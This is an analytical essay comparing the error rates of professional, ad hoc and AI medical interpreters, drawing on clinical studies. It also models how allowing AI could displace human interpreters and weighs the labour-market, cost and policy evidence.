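Whether an approved AI interpreter would improve on a child, a receptionist or a free app depends on how many serious mistakes each makes. Researchers have counted human interpreters' mistakes for more than twenty years. Most tests of AI interpreters are much newer, and hardly any two count mistakes the same way.

### Hospital interpreters, nurses and an 11-year-old

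The best-known counts come from the paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues. For *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters* (2003), they taped and transcribed 13 visits to a hospital's outpatient clinic for children, with interpreting between English and Spanish at each one. Professional hospital interpreters worked at six of the visits. The ad hoc interpreters included nurses, social workers and a patient's 11-year-old sibling.

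The team found 396 errors, or about 31 a visit. Just over half were omissions. Another 16% were "false fluency", in which an interpreter uses a wrong word or one that doesn't exist in the language. The rest were substitutions, additions or the interpreter's own views. The researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have changed the child's care. One interpreter left out a question about drug allergies. Another told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears.

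Potentially consequential errors made up 77% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors and 53% of the hospital interpreters'. These percentages don't measure how often each group made errors. An interpreter who makes two errors, both serious, scores 100%, while one who makes 40, 20 of them serious, scores 50%.

Errors that could have affected care made up 77% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors, 53% of the hospital interpreters' and 63% overall, so the ad hoc interpreters must have made about 165 of the 396 errors and the hospital interpreters about 230. If the other seven visits all had ad hoc interpreters, they made about 24 errors a visit and the hospital interpreters about 39. About 18 of the 24 and 20 of the 39 could have affected care.

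So the 2003 figures don't show that a child with a hospital interpreter faced fewer dangerous errors than a child without one. But thirteen visits are too few to show that the two kinds of help were equally good, and the hospital interpreters may have had longer or more complicated visits, with more chances for error.

Flores and his colleagues later taped another 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families, in the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They published the results in 2012, and Flores describes them in Physician's Weekly. Of the 57 visits, 20 had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc one and 10 had none. Visits without an interpreter could still contain errors, because a remark that nobody interpreted counted as an omission. The team counted 1,884 errors, about 33 a visit, and judged 18% of them potentially consequential, or about six a visit. In one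 kind of error, the family heard "tablespoons" of a medicine instead of "teaspoons", which triples the dose.

Of the errors made, 12% were potentially consequential with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter. The same backward calculation is less precise with three groups, but it gives roughly three to five potentially consequential errors per visit with a professional and about seven in the other visits. In this larger sample, a professional seems to have roughly halved the number. Errors were no less likely to be potentially consequential with an ad hoc interpreter than with no interpreter.

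Training mattered more than job title. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, 2% of them potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, 12% of them potentially consequential. If the medians are counts per visit, as the overall average of 33 suggests, a well-trained interpreter made about one potentially consequential error every four visits, while a less trained one made about four per visit. Years of experience made no difference. A clinic could give a bilingual receptionist 100 hours of training in about two and a half weeks of full-time study.

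How interpreters work also affects accuracy. The International Medical Interpreters Association (IMIA) summarises a comparison of interpreting methods in scripted visits. One method was remote simultaneous interpreting, in which a professional listens from elsewhere and interprets while the doctor is still speaking. The other methods led to 12 times its rate of potential errors of moderate or greater clinical significance. Visits with remote simultaneous interpreting averaged 12.7 minutes, against 18.2 for the next fastest method, an ad hoc interpreter in the room. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that simultaneous interpreters make fewer errors because they have less to remember. If the time saving holds up in real clinics, it would also weaken the most common reason staff give for not calling an interpreter.

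The best overview of human errors is *A systematic review of whether the number of linguistic errors* (2024), which covers research up to October 2024. It found only seven studies, and their methods differed too much to pool the results. Professionals working in person made significantly fewer errors than family members, but not significantly fewer than untrained medical staff. This doesn't prove that nurses interpret as well as professionals, because the studies were few and small, and the review counted anyone employed as an interpreter as a professional, whatever their training. But it does suggest that ad hoc interpreters are not all alike, and a bilingual nurse will know medical terms such as "beta blocker" that a patient's relative may not.

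The reviewers therefore recommend using medical staff rather than relatives when no professional interpreter is available, though US rules treat the two alike. They also found that the gap between professionals and others tended to be wider for more serious diagnoses, such as incurable cancer. That supports reserving scarce professional interpreters for the worst news.

### From errors to harm

Researchers call an error potentially consequential when they judge that it could have affected the patient, but few have followed patients to find out whether it did. Kwan and colleagues searched for studies published from 1996 to 2020 and found 37 on professional interpreting in hospitals, 30 of them American. They did not grade the studies' quality.

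Interpreters had the clearest effect on communication. After one hospital put interpreter phones at the bedside, the share of patients with limited English who gave adequately informed consent to a procedure rose from 29% to 54%. A similar before-and-after study found no real difference in how prepared patients felt to go home, with average scores of 77.2 before and 78.5 after.

Studies disagree on whether interpreters reduce readmissions. In one American study, 24.3% of patients who had no interpreter at admission or discharge were readmitted within 30 days, against 14.9% of those who had one both times. In another, readmissions fell while the hospital ran its interpreting project and rose afterwards. Three more found no link. More recent pooled data suggest that adults who don't share a language with their clinicians are readmitted more often, and that verified interpreting narrows the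 gap.

Doctors choose when to call an interpreter, so comparing patients who had one with patients who didn't can mislead. In one of the studies that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, patients whose doctors used professional interpreters stayed in hospital longest, but they were also the sickest. Someone who looked only at length of stay would mistakenly conclude that interpreters delay recovery. Comparisons could also make interpreters look more helpful than they are, if well-run wards both call interpreters more often and discharge patients more safely.

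If researchers struggle to detect the effect of a trained professional on patients' health, a difference between help from an app and help from a patient's daughter will be even harder to detect. The recent accuracy tests of AI count mistakes or use raters' scores, and none of them followed patients to see who took the right dose.

### AI interpreters and doctors' actual words

The closest recent comparison on real medical speech, by Feinberg and colleagues, used 14 passages from recordings of doctors in outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept every "um". For each of six languages, a researcher read the passages once into the Google Translate app on an iPhone, while trained interpreters interpreted the original recordings. Professional translators who had not heard the English then translated all the results back into English, and two researchers checked these against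 the originals. A clinician with 25 years' experience, who did not know which results came from the app, decided which mistakes mattered medically.

Across 14 passages in each of six languages, the app made a clinically significant error in 28 of 84 passages (33.3%) and the interpreters in 4 (4.8%). One typical error turned "sciatica" into "cyst". The app made such errors in 4 of 28 passages (14.3%) for Spanish and Vietnamese, but in 24 of 56 (42.9%) for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

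The Vietnamese-speaking woman's doctor should therefore expect closer to one bad passage in seven than one in three, though four errors are weak evidence for any prediction. The study also tested the app on a researcher reading clearly instead of a doctor talking over a crying child, which probably helped it. The app translated only doctors' words, not those of patients, who are harder to understand when they are ill or upset. The interpreters had taken recognised four-week courses, but none held national certification, so the most highly qualified interpreters might have had an error rate below 4.8%.

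A scripted test was more favourable to AI. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an app that their own university in Houston had developed. Native speakers of English and Spanish acted out three ear, nose and throat consultations totalling 33 lines. The app and certified medical interpreters each translated the lines, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the anonymised recordings from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities.

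The study was a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.30 points, so the app passed on a quality only if its shortfall was under 0.30 even at the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty.

- Terminology passed, with an average shortfall of 0.07, and so did meaning (0.13) and completeness (0.14).
- Clarity failed, with a shortfall of 0.50.
- Grammar also failed. Its average shortfall of 0.21 was inside the margin, but the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 0.34.
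- Fluency showed the widest gap. The interpreters scored 4.86 and the app 3.72.

When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20, only terminology passed. The clinicians had more clinical confidence in the human version in 49% of comparisons and in the app's version in about 10%, and called the rest a tie.

Much of the app's weakness was therefore in its delivery, which had odd pauses and a flat voice. Some clinicians may have marked the app down because they recognised the synthetic voice, which would make it look worse than it was. Other features of the study make it look better. The actors had clear speech and a script, the developers ran the evaluation, and the raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The app's average score of 4.70 out of 5 for meaning is also a poor measure of safety, because it could reflect a slight loss in many lines or a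 disastrous mistake in one. Singh and colleagues recommend the app as an extra aid where interpreters are scarce, with a human interpreter involved when the stakes are higher. They also cite an earlier evaluation of three commercial apps, which found none suitable for safe two-way conversation in a clinic.

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice between software and people. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 heart and lung consultations, recorded at a hospital in Taiwan and transcribed word for word, including unfinished sentences. The researchers put the transcripts into GPT-4o and Google Translate, and an assistant read them aloud to UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app. Eight medical interpreters rated the translations of 40 exchanges for accuracy from 0 to 5. GPT-4o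 had a median score of 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk each had 2.

The two weaker tools are closely related. UD Talk's translation relies mainly on Google's technology, and the two produced identical output for 87% of exchanges. The gap between them and GPT-4o is probably smaller in ordinary use than the scores suggest, because the researchers chose which exchanges to rate and dropped any that all three tools had translated identically. GPT-4o also worked from an accurate written transcript that identified each speaker, so it never had to recognise speech. No human interpreted the same consultations, so we can't tell from the scores how GPT-4o compares with a person. But the result does limit what we can conclude from Feinberg and colleagues' study, which measured Google Translate, the tool that free clinics actually use. Other AI systems may make far fewer errors on the same words.

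Newer evidence from outside medicine suggests that software still falls behind people in conversation. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems, including those built into Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all interpreting from English into Chinese while the speaker was talking. On a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, the best system's scores for meaning were in the upper part of the human range. On an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, no system came close to the better humans. Two expert interpreters, one of them Ding, scored everything from anonymised material.

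A clinic visit is much more like the interview than the speech, because patients hesitate, correct themselves and answer a different question from the one the doctor asked. Ding tested only one pair of languages, in February 2026, and a doctor asking about tablets uses shorter sentences than a chief executive discussing the economy. Even so, the difference between the two recordings is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure from scripted consultations, including Singh and colleagues'.

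### Written instructions

Software has translated discharge sheets more accurately than speech. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences in emergency discharge instructions accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Both did worse in Russian.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024. Each tool translated four sets of instructions written by emergency doctors, covering abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy, into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language rated the results without knowing which tool had produced them. Copilot and Google Translate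 made potentially harmful errors in Albanian and Portuguese, often by mistranslating an abbreviation or leaving it unexplained. ChatGPT-4 made none, and the Vietnamese translator found no harmful errors from any of the tools.

The earlier studies that the same paper reviews are less encouraging for Vietnamese speakers. In one, ChatGPT had an unacceptably high error rate in Vietnamese on instructions for care after a child's circumcision. In another, volunteer native speakers rated Vietnamese translations of common discharge phrases 77.5% accurate. The three results may all be right, because translations can be safe for a broken wrist but not for a surgical dressing, and a professional translator and a volunteer may differ over what counts as a mistake.

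*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports that a professional translation of written instructions takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more commonly several days. A patient leaving the emergency department will therefore usually get instructions in English, a machine translation, or a machine translation that a human has quickly corrected. The evidence on corrected translations is good. It is less clear that an unchecked translation is better than English instructions, because English instructions can't mislead a patient who can't read them, and a relative may translate them properly at home.

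### The comparison nobody has made

Researchers have compared professional interpreters with relatives and with software, but no published study seems to have counted the errors an AI interpreter and an ad hoc one make on the same speech.

Filling the gap by comparing the two sets of figures could mislead. Suppose a doctor speaks 1,500 words during a visit (an invented figure), or about 19 passages of the length that Feinberg and colleagues used. At their overall error rate, Google Translate would get about six of those passages wrong. Flores's 2012 study found about six potentially consequential errors a visit across all kinds of help, so the app would seem about as good as the help those families got.

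The figures for professionals show that this reasoning fails. Hospital interpreters made about 20 potentially consequential errors a visit in the 2003 study. Professionals in the 2012 study made three to five a visit, and the best-trained of them made about one every four visits. By the same 1,500-word calculation, the interpreters in Feinberg and colleagues' study would get about one passage wrong per visit. People doing the same job can't differ that much in accuracy, so most of the variation must come from how researchers counted errors.

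The studies counted very different things. Flores's team marked every phrase omitted or altered in a live conversation, in both directions. Feinberg and colleagues marked whole passages of doctors' speech, so a passage with three serious errors counted once. The threshold for a serious error also differed between studies. Raters judged 63% of errors potentially consequential in 2003 and 18% in 2012, although Flores was involved in both studies and the families in both spoke Spanish. Raters in other studies gave scores out of five, which can't be converted into error counts.

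Medical researchers sometimes compare two drugs that nobody has tested against each other by comparing each with a third. Professional interpreters could serve as the common comparison for the app and a relative, but the result depends on which professionals are used. In Feinberg and colleagues' study, the app made seven times as many clinically significant errors as the professionals. In Flores's 2003 study, ad hoc interpreters made about as many potentially consequential errors per visit as professionals did, and in 2012, visits without a professional had about twice as many as visits with one. On those figures, the app looks much worse than a relative. But if the comparison uses only the well-trained interpreters of 2012, visits without a professional had nearly thirty times as many such errors, and the app looks much better.

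A good system translating between English and Spanish came close to certified interpreters on meaning and terminology, at least with a script, while relatives made significantly more errors than professionals in the studies that compared them. Such a system plausibly already makes fewer mistakes than an untrained relative in a routine conversation. For Burmese or Amharic, the free app got well over a third of passages wrong, so we can't assume it does better than a bilingual relative.

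Emerson's argument from emergency departments doesn't account for this difference between languages. A department where most families speak French would reach a different conclusion about the same software than one where most speak Urdu.

### Mistakes that someone can catch

The number of mistakes matters less if somebody notices them in time. Relatives and software tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Omissions made up 52% of the errors that Flores and colleagues counted in 2003. In a Toronto children's hospital, Brandenberger and colleagues tested Google Translate on a simulated visit by a child with a fever and a cough, using 109 paragraphs of dialogue in each of five languages. The software left words out of 5 of the 545 paragraphs and registered a different word from the one spoken in 69.

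Ding found the same contrast in simultaneous interpreting. Humans left things out and rearranged them to keep the overall message, while even the best AI systems were more likely to distort the meaning. Ding also warns against adding up errors of different kinds, citing a comparison of Greek interpreting in which the human made 49 errors and the AI made 28, although their rates of major errors were similar. A skilled interpreter can drop a repeated phrase without losing any meaning, but a child who leaves out a symptom because she doesn't know the word for it may omit the most important information in the visit.

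A doctor can sometimes tell when a family interpreter leaves something out. If a mother talks for half a minute and her daughter translates this as "she's fine", he can ask again. He is much less likely to notice when the daughter softens an answer or adds her own view, because a smooth answer gives him no reason to doubt it.

Software usually sounds equally smooth whether it is right or wrong, but it can show speakers a transcript to check. In Brandenberger and colleagues' test, the app displayed the transcript in the speaker's own language before it read out the translation. A professional interpreter played the parent and a bilingual clinician played the doctor. When either saw a wrong word in the transcript of what they had just said, they repeated the sentence, up to twice. The table shows what happened to the paragraphs that the app first got wrong.

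| Language | Wrong at first, out of 109 | Caught and corrected | Caught but not corrected | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| French | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Urdu | 22 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Arabic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mandarin | 17 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Spanish had the most mistakes at first but ended with 94% of paragraphs right, because speakers could see and repair most of the errors. Mandarin began with fewer mistakes but ended at 87%. Judging a system only by its first attempt would therefore rank these two languages in the wrong order.

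The speaker can spot words the app misheard by reading the transcript, such as "little one" turning into "Italy won", but not translation mistakes, because the transcript shows their own words correctly. Nobody caught these translation errors, though some were absurd enough for the listener to question. A parent's Urdu sentence about two or three extra nappies came out in English as "between one and 2000 diapers". In French, "he's pretty congested" became "he is really pissed off". In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, the app translated a child's congestion as a traffic jam.

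Errors that sound plausible are more dangerous. In Urdu and Mandarin, the app turned a question about whether the baby was drinking into one about drinking alcohol. A parent might answer "no", and the doctor would then record that a feverish baby had stopped drinking. The app translated a fever's temperature correctly from Urdu only when the parent used English numerals, and it risked confusing four and ten when a Taiwanese speaker used Mandarin. A doctor or parent would have no reason to suspect that a fever of 40 degrees or a dose every four hours was a mistranslation.

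The test dates from early 2023, and newer systems probably avoid many of these mistakes. But if a system shows a transcript only in the speaker's own language, the speaker will still be able to check for some mistakes and not others. The two speakers were also professionals looking for faults, while a worried parent may not read the screen.

Translating the output back into English gives the doctor a second check. In 2023 Nikita Mehandru and colleagues found that this helped physicians identify critical errors in machine translation, according to Medical Xpress' *Reliable emergency room translations might be job for humans, AI together* (2024). Back-translation would catch the 2,000 nappies but might miss the traffic jam if the Arabic word came back as "congestion".

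Some precautions work with any kind of helper. The systematic review recommends that everyone in the room use short, simple sentences, since interpreters then omit less. Google Translate also did better with paragraphs that were not too long, although very short ones gave it too little context. For doses, the doctor can write the number of tablets and the times of day on paper and ask the patient to point to them. Numerals look the same in Vietnamese and English, so the patient could spot a "fifty" that should have been "fifteen" without relying on the app or her daughter.

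## Whether allowing AI drives out human interpreters

Even if tests showed that an AI interpreter makes fewer serious mistakes than a relative, allowing it could leave patients worse off overall if hospitals also used it in place of professionals. The overall effect depends on how many patients would get AI instead of a relative, how many would get it instead of a professional, and how much each group would gain or lose.

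### The break-even condition

Let *s* be the number of visits that gain AI, where an untrained person or nobody would otherwise have interpreted. Let *d* be the number of visits that lose a professional because the rules now allow AI. Allowing AI lowers the expected number of patients who come to harm when:

*s* × (harm with untrained or no help − harm with AI) > *d* × (harm with AI − harm with a professional)

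Each "harm" is the chance that a patient is harmed at a visit with that kind of help. The left side is the harm AI prevents, and the right side is the harm displacement causes.

Researchers have counted errors, not harm, so the harm rates in this example are assumptions. The example has 100 visits by patients with limited English. A professional interprets at 30 of them, close to the average in emergency departments, and 5% of those patients are harmed. At the other 70, patients have an ad hoc interpreter or none, and 20% are harmed. In total, 15.5 patients are harmed (1.5 + 14).

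Now suppose that AI reaches 50 of the 70, while the other 20 speak a language it doesn't cover or turn it down. If 12% of patients with AI are harmed, that is 6 of the 50 instead of 10, and the total falls to 11.5. The hospital might then cancel its interpreting contract and use AI for the 30 patients who had professionals. The number harmed among them would rise from 1.5 to 3.6, bringing the total to 13.6, still less than the 15.5 without AI.

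If AI's harm rate is 18%, allowing it reduces the total number of harmed patients by only one, to 14.5. Each visit where AI replaces a professional adds an average of 0.13 harmed patients, so displacing eight professionals cancels the reduction. If the rate is 22%, AI is worse than untrained help, and allowing it increases harm even if it displaces no professionals.

| Harm rate with AI | No professional displaced | 8 displaced | All 30 displaced |
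|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| 18% | 14.5 | 15.5 | 18.4 |
| 22% | 16.5 | 17.9 | 21.6 |

With these assumptions, AI lowers total harm even if it displaces every professional interpreter, as long as its harm rate is below about 14.4%. The amount of displacement determines whether AI lowers total harm only if that rate is between about 14.4% and 20%. People who disagree about the danger of displacement may therefore disagree mainly about how good the software is.

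The example favors AI in one respect, because it assumes that hospitals would otherwise have kept using professionals at 30 visits in 100. Defenders of the human requirement expect pressure for funding to raise that number. Suppose it would have reached 50 within a few years. Without AI, 12.5 patients (2.5 plus 10) would then come to harm. If the arrival of AI freezes professional use at 30, the total is 11.5 with the better software, which is still an improvement, but 14.5 with the weaker software, which is worse. If the better software displaced all 30 professionals, the total of 13.6 would also be worse than 12.5. So *d* should include interpreters whom hospitals never hire as well as those they stop calling.

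Whether displacing human interpreters does harm depends heavily on the AI product. A system from Opalite Health, one of the companies Haynes lists, had better translation quality than certified medical interpreters in a peer-reviewed study with Johns Hopkins Medicine. If that held for live conversation in every language a hospital needs, replacing professionals with it would reduce harm. The free Google app, however, fell far short of interpreters.

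### What an average can hide

An overall harm rate for AI can hide a group of patients for whom it is dangerous. Suppose AI replaces untrained helpers in 50 visits, and 20% of patients come to harm with those helpers. In the 40 visits in Spanish, 10% of patients come to harm with AI, and in the 10 visits in Amharic, 40% do. The overall rate with AI is 16%, lower than with the helpers, but four fewer Spanish speakers and two more Amharic speakers come to harm. A hospital that allowed AI only in Spanish would spare four patients instead of a net two.

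Haynes illustrates the problem with a model that is 95% accurate on Spanish discharge summaries but less than 80% accurate on mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog. Officials at California's health agency told her they trust vendors more when the vendors break down their accuracy figures by language and type of material.

The break-even condition also works differently for different languages. Spanish has many professional interpreters to displace, but the software is comparatively good at it. A language such as Khmu has hardly any, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the software interprets better than a relative. Even so, a small loss of work could matter there. The Health Plan of San Joaquin told Haynes that demand for a less common language can jump when a few members need a lot of care and then fall, which makes it hard to keep interpreters. If software handles half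 the calls in such a language, an agency's only interpreter may leave for other work, and patients at other hospitals would lose her too.

Counting harmed patients also treats a missed appointment and a fatal overdose as equal. Suppose that untrained helpers harm 10 patients in 50 visits, one of them seriously, while AI harms 6, two of them seriously. The number harmed falls by 40%, but the number seriously harmed doubles. If one serious harm counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total is 19 for the helpers and 24 for AI, so AI fails the test. The formula still works if "harm" means the probability of each kind of injury multiplied by its gravity. Somebody then has to decide how much worse one injury is than another, and studies that report only an average accuracy score don't help with that.

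### What a hospital saves by switching

Hospitals have a financial reason to replace interpreters with AI. At Haynes's prices, a twenty-minute visit with a telephone interpreter costs 40 to 100 dollars. Video usually costs more, and an on-site interpreter costs about 45 to 150 dollars an hour or more, with a minimum booking. A clinic with ten telephone visits a day, 250 days a year, would pay 100,000 to 250,000 dollars a year. Some AI companies claim that AI-assisted work cuts costs by 50% to 70%, which would save this clinic 50,000 to 175,000 dollars a year if it applied to its calls.

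The clinic usually pays for interpreting itself. It is not allowed to charge the patient, and Youdelman and de Kervor report that Medicare and most private insurers do not reimburse interpreting. Eighteen states pay for it in fee-for-service Medicaid and CHIP, the public insurance programme for children. In California, health plans reimburse providers for interpreting at their Medicaid patients' visits. Where a state or health plan pays, a clinic saves little by switching to software, so AI should displace interpreters more slowly. Researchers could test this by comparing the use of professional interpreters in the reimbursing states and elsewhere after clinics adopt AI.

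Fear of lawsuits is a weak deterrent to replacing interpreters with AI. A study commissioned by the National Health Law Program identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 with significant language barriers. In 32 of them the provider had not used a competent interpreter, and in 12 a relative or friend had interpreted, including two children. The cases cost just over 5 million dollars in damages, settlements and legal fees, or about 143,000 dollars each, which is a large sum for a small clinic. But seven known cases a year across many providers will not deter a finance director who could save that much every year.

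### Translation software and jobs

The best evidence that translation software reduces human work comes from outside hospitals. The Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Fewer translators had jobs in the markets where more people adopted the app.

This pattern could arise even if the app took no one's work, because towns short of translators may use it more. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where the app should have had no effect. Both supported the original result. In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs for translators and interpreters would have emerged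 between 2010 and 2023 without the software.

Displacement can happen without dismissals, when jobs that would have existed are never created. In this way, a hospital might keep its one Vietnamese interpreter and, five years later, still not have hired a second.

*How AI has de-skilled translation*, a Financial Times column, describes a similar pattern. Around 2010, growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped, and their pay began to fall relative to the average. Their number has since started to decline. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) cites a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a writers' association. More than a third of the translators who responded had lost work to generative AI, and more than 40% reported a fall in income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Publishers also have no legal duty to hire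 a qualified human.

An NPR report on Michigan Public (2024) disputed the gloomier forecasts, saying that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". In it, Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, said that computer translation between major languages had been very good for quite a while. The report is compatible with Frey's estimate, since an occupation can grow more slowly for years without collapsing.

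These findings are hard to apply to a clinic. The law requires clinics to offer qualified interpreters, which should slow displacement, whereas a company translating its website can drop its translator at any time. On the other hand, Frey's figures end in 2023, before the much better systems now on sale, and mostly cover software that people used for text. The labour studies make displacement a serious possibility but don't provide a value for *d*.

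Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that machine translation reduced demand for workers who speak Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. If hospitals follow that pattern, they will hire fewer bilingual nurses and receptionists, who are some of the better ad hoc interpreters. Patients without AI would then be harmed more often, and AI would look better by comparison because it had helped reduce the number of bilingual staff.

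### Unpaid hours at LanguageLine

The telephone interpreting service LanguageLine cut many of its interpreters' hours in 2025, according to the NPR investigation in Michigan Public's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026). Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English, sometimes came back from lunch to find she had no more work that day. Her income from the company fell by 18% in a year, and other interpreters lost between 5% and 34%, according to tax forms.

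LanguageLine, which is also testing AI software for basic interpreting, blames lower volumes and "new policies instituted by the current administration". It says the pilot covers routine, repetitive tasks that its interpreters rarely handle, and calls this "market expansion". In the formula, that amounts to claiming that *s* is large and *d* is close to zero. The company sells both human and AI interpreting, so its account should be checked against its call records, which it hasn't published.

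LanguageLine's financial results fit the company's own explanation better than they fit the idea that customers are switching to AI. Its parent company, TP (2025), described a "highly challenging business environment for interpretation activities in the US". The reporter Hugo Lhomedet attributed LanguageLine's troubles to reduced demand and to late payments during the US government shutdown. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue in the division that includes LanguageLine was 5.5% lower than a year earlier on a like-for-like basis, but TP (2026) reported that LanguageLine had driven an improvement during the quarter. If LanguageLine had been losing customers to software, the trend would probably not have reversed so soon, although one quarter is weak evidence.

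AMN, a rival, also came under pressure. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, its managers partly blamed competition in language services for falling profit margins and mentioned clients leaving. The competitors could be offering software or cheaper human interpreters.

LanguageLine interpreters sat at home without pay while many patients went without an interpreter. The company still had gaps in rare languages, as Contra Costa found, but Valerus speaks Haitian Creole. For widely spoken languages, at least, hospitals could have had many more interpreted visits without anyone training new interpreters.

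The rate of harm with a professional interpreter can also change. LanguageLine interpreters used to have a minute or two between calls, but several told NPR that they now get only a mandatory 15 seconds. Anna Mancino, who interpreted between Polish and English for eight years, said that people lose focus and start making mistakes. LanguageLine replied that it does not want this for its interpreters. Tight scheduling may also lengthen waits, since a company that pays for less idle time has fewer interpreters free when calls suddenly increase. Price competition from AI could make human interpreting worse in these ways before AI replaces any interpreters.

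### Interpreters who check drafts

Children's Hospital Los Angeles is the most hopeful example of AI working alongside interpreters. About 70% of its patients speak Spanish, and its interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge, which limited them to about four a day. Now software from Jaide Health produces a draft, and an interpreter corrects and approves it before the family receives it. Haynes reports that this takes 5 to 10 minutes and that every interpreter uses the tool for written discharge instructions. In an evaluation by Jaide, the interpreters rated more than 99% of the Spanish summaries medically acceptable.

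An interpreter who spends two hours on each discharge can finish four in a working day. At ten minutes each, those four take forty minutes, which frees more than seven hours. If the hospital uses that time for live conversations, AI has increased the number of visits with a professional and *d* is negative, but if it cuts posts, AI has displaced interpreters. Haynes reports that the change frees time for more complex cases, but she does not say how many staff or interpreted visits there were before and after.

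The time saved in Los Angeles is also surprisingly large. In the comparison by Brewster and colleagues, correcting a draft was a little over twice as fast as translating from scratch, while the Los Angeles figures imply it was at least twelve times as fast. Discharge papers there may be much longer, and the two hours may have included copying, formatting and waiting for documents. Interpreters may also be reading less closely now, which a hospital could check by putting deliberate errors into some drafts.

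Jaide retrains its model on the translators' corrections. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* traces, over decades, how translators' work has improved translation software. Translation memories, which store past translations for reuse, began as productivity tools for translators and became training data for machine translation. A hospital that lets its interpreters go therefore also loses the people whose corrections make the software safer.

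Other Californian organisations make the same promise as the Los Angeles hospital. Asian Health Services sees AI as a way to stretch its staff rather than cut costs, though it expects budget cuts. Haynes concludes that AI is changing interpreters' work, not replacing them. But all her examples come from a state where the law still requires human interpreters, so they can't show what hospitals would do if a regulator relaxed the requirement.

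Clinics that already use AI for live speech would offer a better test. The start-up No Barrier has its interpreting software, which can pass a call to a human, at more than 150 sites in 12 states, including community health centres. Researchers could compare how many minutes of professional interpreting those sites bought in the year before and the year after they adopted the software. Similar clinics without the software would show how much of any change came from the market as a whole. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

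### The official-English order

Governments can also cut human language help and offer AI in its place. Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language in March 2025, also revoked a 2000 order directing federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English.

The Office of the Attorney General's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) told agencies how to carry out the new order. The Justice Department planned to "minimize non-essential multilingual services", suspended its public website on language access, and withdrew its guidance to organisations that receive its funds. It asked other agencies to consider offering programmes only in English where the law permits. It also encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save costs, and to consider spending any savings from translation on English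 teaching.

Youdelman and de Kervor stress that the order applies only to federal agencies, which may keep their existing services. It therefore doesn't let the Vietnamese-speaking woman's clinic cancel its telephone contract. But it shows that a government may present AI as a reason to spend less on human help, as opponents of AI interpreting predicted.

It is harder to tell whether AI displaces interpreters in these agencies. If an agency would have closed its Vietnamese helpline anyway because of the order, a translation app helps callers who would otherwise have nobody. If the agency closes the helpline only because the app lets it claim that it still serves Vietnamese speakers, the app has displaced the helpline's staff. The Justice Department recommended cuts and AI together, so later figures on federal language services are unlikely to separate their effects.

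### More human help instead

At any one visit, a professional reduces the patient's risk more than AI does. In the worked example, replacing an untrained helper with a professional lowers the risk by 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for the better AI. To spare the same four patients harm without that AI, the hospital would need professionals at about 57 visits in 100 instead of 30. At 40 to 100 dollars a visit, the 27 extra visits would cost roughly 270 to 670 dollars for each patient spared harm. Matching the weaker AI would require professionals at only about seven more visits.

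Regulators can also combine the two remedies. If professional interpreters covered 57 visits and the better AI covered 31 of the other 43, about 9 patients would be harmed instead of 15.5. Regulators would have to choose only if allowing AI stopped hospitals from hiring or calling interpreters.

Interpreters may save hospitals more than they cost. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a 2017 study by Leah Karliner and colleagues of a hospital that gave patients more convenient access to professional interpreters. Readmissions fell, and the researchers estimated a saving of 161,404 dollars a month per hospital after paying for the interpreting.

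That estimate depends on interpreters having caused the fall in readmissions, and other studies of interpreters and readmission have had conflicting results. The saving also doesn't always go to whoever pays for the calls. An outpatient clinic that spends 70 dollars on a telephone interpreter gets nothing back when its patient stays out of a separate hospital. If Karliner's result holds more widely, insurers have a reason to pay for interpreting, and a government could require them to.

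Staff may not call an interpreter even when it is convenient. The hospitals in Bern and Kingston hardly used their round-the-clock telephone interpreters, and training staff in Bern made little difference. A method that doesn't rely on busy clinicians remembering to call might work better.

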